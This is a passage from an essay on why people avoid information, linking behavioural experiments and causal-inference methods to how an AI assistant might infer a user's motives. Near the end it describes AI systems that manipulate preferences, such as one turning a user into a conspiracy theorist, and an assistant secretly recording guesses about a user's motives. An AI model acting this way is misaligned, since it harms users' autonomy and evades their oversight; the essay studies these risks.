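Dread is harder to isolate in these games because little in them is frightening. In 2017, the economists Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff reported an experiment in which participants could pay to avoid a test for either of two herpes viruses. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores, while HSV-2 usually causes genital herpes, which people fear more. Participants were three times as likely to pay to avoid the HSV-2 test as the HSV-1 test.

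People who pay to avoid a test result are unlikely to be inattentive or indifferent, and a dislike of needles should apply equally to both tests. But the design doesn't rule out concern about their image. Someone who learns that they have a sexually transmitted infection may feel obliged to tell their partners, and not knowing lets them stay silent without feeling dishonest. HSV-2 also carries more stigma than HSV-1.

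In a companion experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff let people pay to learn a lottery result early, when knowing it couldn't help them decide anything. People were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. Usefulness can't explain this result, and neither can image concern in the sense used here, because nobody else could be harmed. The result shows that people want some information because of how it makes them feel. Dread as a motive also requires this, but the experiment tested it only with good news.

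Huntington's disease is a much more serious case. It is a fatal brain disease that each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting, and a genetic test can show who will develop it. In 2013, Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey reported that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it made decisions such as when to retire much as if they didn't have the disease, whereas people who knew they had it behaved quite differently.

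Indifference is a poor explanation, because the result would apparently have changed people's plans. Inattention is also unlikely in people who have watched a parent fall ill. But the study is observational, so it can't rule out every other explanation. Some people may have worried about discrimination, or about having to tell their relatives about a bad result. A person who wants children might prefer not to know for reasons closer to image concern.

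People at higher risk were also more likely to get tested, which is the opposite of what a simple account of dread predicts. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey suggest that people enjoy being hopeful but plan badly as a result. As signs of the disease appear, hope becomes harder to maintain and bad planning does more harm, so more people take the test. If they are right, an experiment that tests for dread by varying only the chance of bad news could give the wrong answer, because changing that chance also changes how useful the news would be.

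Surveys can rule out fewer motives than experiments can. In *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, a survey of just over 1,000 people, distress caused by information was the strongest predictor of avoiding news about the pandemic, which fits dread as a motive. But people who distrusted their sources also avoided more news, perhaps because they thought it useless. When the analysis controlled for these factors, people with *less* general anxiety avoided more news.

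### From sixty cents to a sick tenant

In American online workers and students, the experiments separate image concern fairly well from inattention but less well from price-dependent indifference. The Frankfurt students' payments show that some ignorance is deliberate. In the medical studies of dread, inattention and indifference are unlikely explanations, but none of these designs separates dread from image concern in the same people.

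Even for image concern, the results vary between populations and tasks. Grossman and Hua list experiments in Norway, in donation settings and in games based on trust that found no effect. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* found no evidence of willful ignorance online, and people gave no less with incomplete information.

Exley and Kessler's Studies 5 and 6 took place in the same month with similar workers, but Study 6 paid ten times as much. The estimated share of avoidance due to image concern was 14% with the smaller payoffs and 29% with the larger ones. Given the sample sizes, the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction, since people with more to gain from selfishness have more to excuse. Raising the payoffs didn't reduce avoidance in the standard version, so people weren't ignoring the button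 merely because sixty cents was too little to bother with.

Six dollars is still far less than several months' rent. An online worker sees the button once, in a task that takes a few minutes, while Ruth has had six months to open the link. Larger stakes and more time should make inattention a less likely explanation for her than for the workers. They also make the news more frightening and an excuse more valuable, so the experiments can't show which of the other motives becomes more likely. The Huntington's study does show that people sometimes avoid information even when much depends on it.

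## The share of a motive in a population and the motive of one person

Exley and Kessler's Study 1 shows that fewer people avoid information when they have nothing to gain by it, but it can't show which people would change their behavior. Suppose Tom, one of the online workers, stood to earn the extra ten cents and picked option A without looking. If he avoided the information because the money was his, he would have looked had it gone to someone else. That claim is on the third of Pearl's levels, the counterfactual one, because it compares what Tom did with what he would have done in a situation that didn't happen.

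The experiment compares groups instead. A computer randomly assigned people to the version with their own money at stake or to the control, so the two groups were alike on average before they started. With their own money at stake, 67% avoided the information, compared with 54% in the control. The 13-point difference is a fair estimate of how much switching to the control lowers the rate of avoidance, but it doesn't show what the switch would have done to Tom.

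### Four response types

A participant's response type is what they would do in each of the two versions. There are four types, and Study 1 doesn't determine how common each one is. Here are two populations that would both produce its results.

| Response type | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids in both versions | 54% | 21% |
| Avoids only with own money at stake | 13% | 46% |
| Avoids only in the control | 0% | 33% |
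| Looks in both versions | 33% | 0% |

In both populations, the first two rows add up to 67%, and the first and third add up to 54%. The share of people who avoid only when they stand to gain could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 46%. Tom belongs to the 67% who avoided with their own money at stake, so the chance that he would have looked in the control is between 19% (13/67) and 69% (46/67).

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, give the general formula. Let *p*₁ be the share who avoid when they stand to gain and *p*₀ the share who avoid when they don't. The share who avoid *only* when they stand to gain is then

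at least max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) and at most min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

Dividing both limits by *p*₁ gives the range for the people who avoided. Tian and Pearl call this quantity the probability of necessity, the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. They prove that nobody can narrow the range without other kinds of data or stronger assumptions. More participants would only make the estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₀ more precise. That would help here, because the standard error of the 13-point difference is five points, but even an infinitely large Study 1 would leave a range about 50 points wide for Tom.

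When someone exposed to a chemical falls ill, judges have often asked whether exposure at least doubles the risk, because above that point the formula's lower limit passes 50% and the exposure probably caused the illness. Having one's own money at stake did not double the rate of avoidance in any of Exley and Kessler's six studies. Study 4 came closest, with 62% avoiding against 41% in the control. The lower limit is therefore below 50% in every study and the upper limit is above 60%, so none of them shows or rules out that a particular avoider would probably have looked in the control.

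### When the answer is 19%

If we assume monotonicity, meaning that an intervention moves nobody in the opposite direction to the average, the range shrinks to a single number. In Study 1, this means that nobody avoids only in the control. The third row of the table is then zero, only Population 1 is left, and the chance that Tom would have looked is 19%.

In Exley and Kessler's formal model, this assumption holds for people who pay attention, because image concern can only add a reason to avoid looking. Anyone who looks despite it would also look without it. The model also includes inattentive people, who might click at random and so avoid the information two times in three. If half of all participants did this, about 11% of participants would, by chance, avoid the information with their own money at stake and look in the control, and another 11% would do the reverse. These two groups cancel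 out in the averages, so the 13-point difference would still equal the share of people whom image concern had swayed. But 24% of participants would avoid the information only when their own money was at stake, nearly half of them by chance.

Some people may also have a reason to avoid the information only in the control. A worker who concentrates only when his own pay depends on it might look in the standard version and miss the button in the control. In Exley and Kessler's check using payoffs without a conflict, the averages were close, at 44% and 43% in Study 2. But by the same formula, anywhere from 1% to 44% of people could be avoiding only when they have a payoff of their own, with nearly as many doing the opposite.

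In the 2021 version of their paper, Exley and Kessler wrote that "at most" 19% to 34% of the avoidance was due to image concern, meaning its net effect on the rate. They reasoned that people care more about their own money than a stranger's, so the other participant's payoff matters less to their decision when their own money is at stake. Some of the 13 points could come from this instead of image concern. The range from 19% to 69% is compatible with their "at most" because it counts everyone whose avoidance depended on having something to gain, for whatever reason, including people whose changes cancel out in the average. The 2023 version omits the words "at most".

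### What a response type leaves out

Even if we knew Tom's response type, we wouldn't know all his motives. He may have been in a hurry and also wanted an excuse, and either motive alone would have been enough to stop him from looking. He would then avoid looking in both versions, just as Ruth, if she had a back-up motive, would leave her link closed after the city offered to pay. So the people who avoid looking in both versions could include many who care about their image.

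Avoiding only when he has something to gain would not prove that Tom cares about his image either, since he may be one of the people whose indifference depends on the price. In Study 1, that group could be large enough to account for the whole 13 points. The results are therefore compatible with every avoider caring somewhat about their image, and also with none of them caring at all.

### Narrowing the range

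We can learn more about Tom by comparing him with people who resemble him. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that measuring other characteristics of the participants can give narrower limits than Tian and Pearl's. Suppose a quiz taken before the experiment divides people into two groups of equal size, the careful and the hasty. The figures for these groups are invented, but their averages match Study 1.

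| | Avoid, own money at stake | Avoid, control | Avoid only with own money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54% | 18% | 36% to 54% |
| Hasty | 80% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone | 67% | 54% | 18% to 32% |

Applying the formula to each group and averaging the results narrows the range for the whole population from 13–46% to 18–32%. The quiz also shows that monotonicity is false, because hasty people avoid more in the control, and that 13% was too low. We learn even more about individuals. The chance that Tom would have looked in the control is at least 67% if he was careful and at most 12.5% if he was hasty.

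Records of what people do when nobody intervenes can help too, as Tian and Pearl show. Suppose half the owners in a city would have to pay for new pipes, and 80% of them leave their results unread. The city already covers the other half, and 30% of them leave theirs unread. The city then offers to pay for a random sample of all owners, and 35% of the sample leave their results unread. The offer changes nothing for owners who were already covered, so 30% of them still don't look. The average can only be 35% if avoidance among the others fell from 80% to 40%. So between 50% and 75% of the owners who would have had to pay and didn't look would have looked if the city had paid. The trial alone couldn't have shown this, because it mixes the two kinds of owner.

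Even incomplete knowledge of how the causes are related can narrow the range further. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses such knowledge to exclude some populations that would otherwise fit the data.

Adding more versions of the experiment doesn't by itself narrow the range for the original two. With four versions there are 16 response types, and the experimenter still sees each person in only one version. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for the limits when a cause can take more than two values. Extra versions help much more if one can assume that each change removes a reason to avoid looking and never adds one.

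The four versions of Study 3 can be ordered this way. Avoidance was 65% with choosers' own money at stake, 52% in the control, 45% when the payoffs also no longer conflicted, and 20% when there was an active choice as well. If no step moved anyone towards avoidance, only five of the 16 types are possible, and subtraction gives the share of each. About 13% of people would then stop avoiding at the first step, 7% at the second and 25% at the third, while 20% would avoid throughout and 35% would always look. Without that assumption, the share who avoid throughout could be anything from zero to 20%.

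### Testing the same person twice

The obvious remedy is to put Tom through both versions. If every participant did both, an experimenter could count how many people belong to each of the four response types. Exley and Kessler hope that future work will measure altruism and attention within the same person.

Counting types this way assumes that Tom's motives stay the same between the two tests and that there is no carry-over, meaning the first test does not affect the second. In Exley and Kessler's Study 4, students first decided whether to look and then made two more choices with all the payoffs visible. Exley and Kessler left these later choices out of their main comparisons because the first decision could have influenced them.

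What people learn about the task in a first test can distort the results of a second. Suppose Tom overlooks the button in the standard version, notices it just after choosing, and clicks it when he meets the control. He will look like someone who avoids only when he stands to gain. If he had met the control first, he would have looked like someone who avoids only when he doesn't stand to gain. Randomizing the order makes these errors cancel in the averages, but Tom is misclassified either way. People may also repeat their first choice to seem consistent, which would make avoidance appear to depend less on money than it does. This may be one reason tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler found a drop of only two points when the same people faced several versions.

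A longer gap between tests gives people time to forget the first test, but their motives may also change in that time. For Ruth, each test also needs a new result, which may frighten her more or less than the last one did.

Repeated tests also show what a person tends to do, which isn't quite the same as why they did something once. A landlord with many flats might leave 80% of results unread when she would have to pay and 30% when the city would. We can apply the formula to her results instead of a population, treating them as a random sample. For any particular result she left unread when she would have to pay, the chance that she would have read it if the city had been paying is then between 63% and 88%. The range narrows to a single value only if she is perfectly predictable in at least one of the two situations, for instance if she always reads her results when the city would pay.

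### How stable are people's motives?

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, measured how much weight each person gives to different reasons for wanting information. Across five studies with 543 participants, they asked people whether they would like to know each of 40 things. The questions were about finance, health (such as whether they had a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease), and how family and friends would rate them on traits such as intelligence.

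Participants also rated how useful each piece of information would be, how they would feel if they knew it and if they never did, and how often they thought about the subject. For each person, Kelly and Sharot then found the weights of the three motives that best predicted what that person wanted to know. They called a motive dominant if its weight was at least 1.25 times each of the others.

| Subject of the information | People | Usefulness dominant | Feelings dominant | Frequency of thought dominant | None dominant |
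|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own traits (first study) | 80 | 20% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Finance (first session) | 122 | 43% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| Health | 116 | 58% | 20% | 11% | 11% |

The mixture of motives for wanting information depends heavily on the topic. If a value learner assumed that people want health information for the same reasons they want to know what their friends think of them, it would badly underestimate how much usefulness matters in the health case.

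Kelly and Sharot retested some of their participants about three weeks later, with a new list of traits. They measured stability on a scale where 1 means people's weights agreed perfectly across the two sessions and 0 means the first session did not predict the second. Among 124 people asked about their own traits, stability was 0.54 for feelings, 0.56 for frequency of thought and 0.30 for usefulness. Among 82 people asked about finance, it was 0.33 for feelings, 0.02 for frequency of thought and 0.32 for usefulness.

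People therefore differ in lasting ways, but a single session measures any one person only roughly. If Tom cares more than average in one session about how news will make him feel, the best guess is that three weeks later he'll be about half as far above average. Some of this instability may be measurement error, since 40 answers aren't many for estimating three weights.

The weights also come from ratings, not interventions. Someone who dreads a result may rate it as useless to justify not looking, and the method would then record indifference instead of dread. Kelly and Sharot didn't measure image concern, and they excluded people who failed an attention check, so their three motives cover only some of the possible explanations for Ruth's unopened email.

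### From a population to one user

A value learner that handles email for a very large number of people might learn that, among those who have left a test result unread, exactly 70% overlooked the message and 30% dread the news. If it treats them all as forgetful, it will be wrong about 30% of them, and more data of the same kind won't reduce that figure. Treating each user as 70% forgetful and 30% frightened is no better, because a compromise such as a vague, gently worded reminder might be too easy for the forgetful to miss and still upset the frightened.

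A learner can sensibly start from the population's mixture of motives, as long as it updates when it learns something about the individual. Suppose it knows the results of Study 1 and that Tom avoided the information. Its starting probability that he is the type who looks when he has nothing to gain is between 19% and 69%. Tom then plays a new round of the control version and looks. Suppose people of this type look in the control 80% of the time, and other avoiders 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Tom is this type are multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises a starting probability of 19% to just under 50%. The learner can update on further rounds in the same way.

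| Rounds of the control in which Tom looked | Starting from 19% | Starting from 69% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 69% |
| 1 | 49% | 90% |
| 2 | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 94% | 99% |

After three observations of Tom, a 50-point disagreement about the population leaves only a five-point disagreement about him. But the calculation assumes that each round is independent evidence. If looking once taught Tom that the button was there, his second and third looks are weaker evidence of his motive. The 80% and 20% figures are guesses about people in general, so the learner would be overconfident if Tom were more erratic than most.

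### Pooling users with different motives

Companies that train chatbots usually combine many people's judgments about which of two answers is better and fit a single reward function to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when those judgments depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the system's inputs. A user's motive or income can be hidden context.

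In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students applying to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the service for most students and badly harms those who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Here it is the average probability that people prefer an option to each of the alternatives. The score reflects how often people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. Suppose an email system's reminders about unread results have a value of −1 for the 80% of users they mildly annoy and 10 for the 20% who had overlooked the message. Reminders are worth 1.2 per user on average, but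 the system learns not to send them because most users prefer not to get them.

If reminders were worth only 2 to the forgetful users, the average would be −0.4 and the system would be right not to send them. But everyone would still prefer the same option, so the system would receive identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

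Pooling also produces a description that fits none of the users. Every user in the example has a definite preference, and a fifth of them want reminders. But under the formula for noisy choices that Ruth's email system used, the pooled 80–20 split suggests one somewhat erratic user with a mild dislike of reminders (*d* = −1.4 when β is 1).

To detect this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible values for each option instead of a single value. They then calculate *r*², the proportion of the variation in value that the system's inputs explain. A low *r*² suggests that something hidden is influencing people's choices. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Nobody told the system that there were two standards. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the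 helpfulness judgments alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness judgments alone, but 0.53 for the two together.

A system that uses the range of values can be cautious about options that some people might strongly object to. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the low end of its range, the system rated a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases designed to trick it, compared with 25% for the usual method. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

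The *r*² is harder to interpret without another value to compare it with. A second version of the method gave an *r*² of 0.53 for the harmlessness judgments alone, the same as the first version gave for the mixture. A low value can also come from people who are inconsistent, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too. At best, the designers of Ruth's email system could learn from a low value that its users respond to reminders differently. The system would still need evidence about Ruth to find out whether she is one of the forgetful ones.

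## An AI assistant's routine behaviour as an experiment on its user

An email assistant can collect evidence about its user without setting up a special test. It decides every day which messages to put at the top of the inbox, when to send a reminder and how to word it, so the circumstances in which the user looks or doesn't look keep changing. If it reminded Ruth on some days and not others, her responses might show whether she had forgotten the link or was avoiding it.

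An assistant's logs might mislead, because the assistant usually has some reason for sending a reminder on one day and not another, and that reason may be related to what the user would have done anyway. Its past behaviour works as an experiment only if two conditions hold. *Overlap* means that in each kind of circumstance, the assistant had some chance of choosing each option. *No unobserved confounding* means that, among days with the same recorded circumstances, the assistant's choice was unrelated to anything else that affects the user. Anyone with the logs can check for overlap by counting how often the assistant chose each option in each kind of circumstance, but they can't rule out a confounder that nobody recorded.

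### Calm days and tense days

Ruth gets too few test results to illustrate this, so consider Nadia, who has diabetes and wears a sensor that produces a report on her blood sugar every evening. Her assistant sometimes reminds her to open the report. It can also tell from her watch whether she has had a calm day or a tense one. Over 200 days, its logs look like this:

| | Opened after a reminder | Opened without a reminder |
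|---|---|---|
| Calm days | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 |
| Tense days | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All days | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Nadia opens 90% of reports on calm days and 10% on tense days, whether or not the assistant reminds her. In the bottom row, she opens nearly three times as many reports when reminded, but only because the assistant sent most of its reminders on calm days. Someone who read only that row would wrongly conclude that she is inattentive.

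Reweighting the days corrects for this. A calm day had an 80% chance of a reminder, so each calm day with a reminder counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 days. A tense day had a 20% chance, so each tense day with a reminder counts as five. The 72 openings count as 90 and the 2 as 10, which makes 100 openings in 200 days, or 50%. Without a reminder, the 18 openings count as 90 and the 8 as 10, which is 50% again, so the reminders made no difference.

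This fits dread, since bad news may be harder to face at the end of a tense day. But the assistant varied only the reminders, not Nadia's mood. She may be tense on the days she works late, and then too tired to read anything. The reweighted figures are evidence against the kind of forgetting that a reminder would cure, but they don't show what stops her from reading on tense days.

The estimates also depend heavily on two openings among the 20 reminders sent on tense days. With so few reminders, the true rate of opening on such days could be as high as 32%. Each tense day counts five times in the estimate, so two more openings would have raised it from 50% to 55%.

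An assistant could easily fall into this pattern. If its designers reward it when Nadia opens a report soon after a reminder, it will learn to send reminders on calm days, when she would have opened the report anyway. Its success rate will rise, and the reminders will seem to work.

### When only calm days get reminders

Suppose the assistant sends a reminder on every calm day and never on a tense one, and Nadia opens 90% of reports after a reminder and 10% without. We would see this if she dreaded the news on tense days and the reminders did nothing. We would also see it if her mood didn't matter and she forgot nine reports in ten without a reminder. As with Carla and Ben, two of the four cells are empty, and more days under the same rule won't fill them. Reweighting can't help, because there are no tense days with a reminder to weight more heavily.

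If the assistant skipped the reminder on some calm days, its logs could show the effect of reminders on calm days, but still not on tense days, when Nadia usually doesn't look and her motive matters most.

Researchers who evaluate recommendation systems face the same problem when they use one system's logs to predict how another would perform. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) defines "full support" as the condition that the old system gave some probability to every action the new one might take in the same context. Reweighting the logs gives the right answer on average when this condition holds, but the estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't.

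Two papers offer partial remedies. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the boundary between two actions. If Nadia's assistant sends a reminder whenever her tension score is below 50, days with scores of 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the reminder. Comparing them shows a reminder's effect on a middling day, but not on her worst days. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) relies instead on the randomness in what users click. That could help with the order of messages in an inbox, but not with a reminder that the assistant never sent.

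### Accidental experiments in chat logs

Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can get an answer in one conversation and a refusal in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to estimate whether refusals drive people away. The method compares conversations that began with nearly identical requests and adjusts statistically for the content and riskiness of each request.

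Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 cases, each combining one model with one collection of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of these six estimates was an increase of 8 points, with a margin of error of about 14, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request. So even if an assistant correctly estimates how its behaviour affects a user, it may not learn the user's motive, since people may keep writing because they are frustrated.

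The comparison could still be confounded. For example, a request might contain a phrase that people use to get around safety rules. If the chatbot reacts to the phrase but the similarity measure doesn't capture it, and people who use such phrases are also unusually persistent, the estimate will be wrong. Kireyev calculates how strongly a hidden factor would have to affect refusals to overturn each result, but this can't rule such a factor out. The designers of Nadia's assistant could avoid the problem by having the software randomize each reminder and record the probabilities it used.

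Randomly assigning the first message doesn't make the rest of the conversation an experiment, because what follows depends partly on who the user is. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down, while the troll trades insults with the chatbot. Both were in the "uncivil" group, but they had very different conversations.

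Nadia's assistant might choose at random between a blunt opening and a gentle one, then switch to gentler wording whenever she replies "not now". Gentle messages later in the conversation would then be correlated with unopened reports, because her reluctance caused both. To learn the effect of the later wording, the assistant would have to randomize it too, with probabilities that depended only on what it had recorded so far.

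### Small randomised prompts

Health researchers run experiments like this deliberately. In a *micro-randomised trial*, an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt, often hundreds of times per person. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes one for HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Five times a day for 42 days, the app suggested a short walk with 30% probability, a minute or two of movement with 30% probability, and otherwise nothing. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next half hour.

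In pilot tests, people missed about one suggestion a day because they had left their phones in a bag or a coat pocket. The researchers increased the average from two suggestions a day to three so that people would see about two. Missed reminders can also mislead an assistant about a user's motives. A reminder that Nadia never sees can't cure her inattention, but if the assistant counted it, she would look like someone who had seen it and still avoided the report. Sending more reminders may not solve the problem, since people who get too many can stop noticing them.

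HeartSteps never sent a suggestion when its sensors indicated that someone might be driving. Qian and colleagues point out that data from a trial with such a rule can inform only apps that also do nothing while people drive. Similarly, there may be good reasons never to remind Nadia about her blood sugar on a tense day, but if her assistant never does, it can't learn how she would respond.

*The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that resembles Nadia's case more closely. People trying to quit smoking wear sensors for ten hours a day over ten days, and software classifies each minute as stressed or not. Stressed minutes are rarer, so an app that ignored stress would send few reminders during them. The app therefore randomises separately in the two states, so that each person gets an average of 1.5 reminders a day in each state to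 do a relaxation exercise.

Nadia's assistant could do the same by sending a reminder each day with a 50% chance. Suppose reminders raised her rate of opening reports on tense days from 10% to 30%. With 20 reminders in 100 tense days, the standard error of the estimated difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the assistant could easily miss the effect. With 50 reminders in those 100 days, it would be about 8 points.

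However, Dempsey and colleagues designed their trial to estimate averages across people. Estimating an effect for Nadia alone usually means assuming that the effect of a reminder doesn't carry over to later days and that reminders always work equally well for her.

Overlap can also fail in practice even when the design provides for it. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, planned to send prompts to 38 smokers at moments of both high and low negative emotion. The technology didn't detect the moments of high negative emotion as planned, so the analysis covered only moments of low negative emotion. Participants reported less negative emotion after prompts in the second week, but this doesn't show whether the prompts help people who are already upset.

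### Asking questions

An assistant can also choose questions that should reveal the most about what its user wants. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), an assistant can ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, to discover one to three unstated preferences. Success tends to fall as the number of preferences rises. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), the assistant asks a simulated shopper short questions until it is confident about what the shopper is looking for. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the user can stop answering, so the assistant may not get to ask everything.

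These systems try to learn what a person wants, which is easier than learning why they avoid something. In the 2025 test the user always answers truthfully, but real people may sincerely give a false reason. Silence also has more than one possible cause. If Nadia ignores the question "Would you like to see tonight's report?", she may be dreading the report or just tired of questions.

Even a clear "no" can be hard to interpret. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) considers an assistant that draws several conclusions from a conversation and then makes a suggestion that the user rejects. The assistant can tell that something went wrong, but not which conclusion was mistaken. Suppose Nadia's assistant infers that she wants to see her reports, likes graphs and is happy to receive them at nine o'clock. If she dismisses the graph it sends at nine, she may only have wanted it earlier.

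Sometimes users don't yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a different type of pet in a piece of work but hasn't realised that they want a cat. The user can't answer "what type of pet?", but may recognise that a cat is right when the assistant suggests one. In this model, people find out what they want partly through the assistant's responses, so the assistant can't measure their preferences without affecting what they discover.

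### When the user adapts

Nadia will also learn the assistant's habits. Suppose 70% of her reports contain good news. To test for dread, the assistant picks half of the good evenings at random and tells her there is nothing to worry about. If dread stops her from opening reports, she should open more of them on those evenings. But an evening with no announcement now has a 46% chance of bad news, up from 30%. Once Nadia notices the pattern, she will take the assistant's silence as a warning. The test then overstates her usual dread, because it has made the other evenings more frightening.

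Reminders can cause the inattention they seem to reveal. If the assistant nearly always reminds Nadia, she may stop keeping the report in mind and forget it whenever no reminder comes. A randomised comparison would show that she now depends on reminders, but not that she was forgetful before she had an assistant.

People also behave differently when they know that a system is learning from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people changed their answers because they thought they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Nadia might open reports she doesn't read so that the assistant stops nagging her, or ignore useful reminders so that it sends fewer.

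### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether designers could change people's choices to fit the rule a system assumes they follow, instead of changing the rule to fit people. Participants learned to play a game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, and gains one per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then said which path was better in each of a series of pairs of short paths.

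One possible rule is to prefer the path that scores more points along the way. Another is to prefer the path with less *regret*, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose each coin adds a point and each move loses one. One path collects two coins in three moves but leads away from the destination, while the other makes three moves towards it and collects nothing. The first scores −1 and the second −3, so the first is better by the points rule. But the first ends six moves further from the destination, which outweighs its two-point lead, so the second is better by the regret rule.

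Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people's choices, each with a control group:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each path's points to 39 people and each path's regret to 43 others, while 42 people saw neither. Choices fitted the displayed measure better than the control group's did (*p* < 0.01 for both).
- **Training.** Ten people learned to calculate points and ten learned to calculate regret. Both groups' choices moved towards the rule they had learned (*p* < 0.01). When other participants trained in one game and then judged paths in a new one, only the training in points had a clear effect.
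- **Changing the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards the points rule (*p* < 0.05). Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no statistically significant effect. Each group had nine people.

In most cases, a system that assumed the intended rule also learned a better reward function from the influenced choices than from the control group's. The training in points within the original game was an exception and led to a worse reward function. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to move people towards a third rule significantly moved them towards the regret rule instead. Most groups were so small that a few unusual participants could have affected the results.

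Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing what they want. Their participants learned the scoring system beforehand, so the researchers knew what they were supposed to value. Nadia's assistant has no such knowledge about her. If it asks "Would you rather not see upsetting results tonight?", it invites her to answer as someone who dreads the results would. Asking "Shall I remind you later?" makes the same hesitation look like forgetfulness.

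This kind of influence is useful when designers have already chosen a rule and want people to follow it consistently, but it's a problem when the rule is the hypothesis being tested. If the assistant has taught Nadia to describe her choices in terms of dread, her answers will fit a model based on dread even if she was only busy.

### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also change a person's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can affect θ as well as the outside world. The same event can therefore be good by the person's present standards and bad by their later ones, and there may be no policy that is best by both.

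In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them at first, so the first one has a value of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is then worth 100 to him. If the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

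Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in". They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks encouraging unwanted influence or is so cautious that the assistant may do almost nothing.

Something similar could happen to Nadia. An assistant that maximised her satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she no longer cared about the reports. Its logs would then correctly describe her as indifferent, but the assistant would have caused that indifference. Or it might conclude in March that she would rather not know, and never mention the reports again. If she changed her mind in June, it would have no record of how she had responded to a reminder since March.

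Randomising each evening's reminder doesn't reveal a slow change of this kind, because the evenings with and without a reminder share the same history. The assistant could instead randomly assign each month frequent or few reminders, then compare only the evenings without a reminder. If Nadia opened more reports on those evenings in months with frequent reminders, the earlier reminders must have had a lasting effect. The comparison wouldn't show whether she had formed a habit or had come to want the information.

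### Which logs to trust

An assistant has good reason to treat its logs as evidence about a user's motives if it chose between options at random with known probabilities and recorded everything those probabilities depended on. It should also know whether the user saw each message, and have tried each option often enough in the circumstances that matter. It shouldn't rely on logs from a fixed rule, or from a system that kept adjusting its timing without recording how. In Nadia's case, it should also give less weight to anything logged after she worked out what its messages or silence meant.

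Nadia's earlier behaviour provides a partial check for confounding. Tonight's reminder can't affect whether she opened yesterday's report. If the two are still related after reweighting, the assistant's choice probably depended on something missing from the record, such as a bad week at work. Finding no relation is only mildly reassuring, because the check would miss a confounder that lasts a single day.

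Even a perfect record of reminders can't distinguish dread from image concern. Ruth's assistant has only one unopened email to learn from, but if she agreed, it could randomise reminders about her bank statements and medical letters. People's motives vary with the subject, though, so the result would be weak evidence about why she hasn't opened the lead test results.

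## Ethical limits on probing what a person has chosen not to know

Ruth's assistant could follow the city's link itself and wrong her by telling her the result she has avoided learning. It could also wrong her by telling her that she left the link closed to protect her money, a motive she may never have admitted to herself. Or it could secretly record its guess about her motive and act on it, so that she never finds out that software has been studying her reasons. The assistant can't end this secrecy without exposing the motive, so avoiding one wrong can mean committing another.

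### The right not to know

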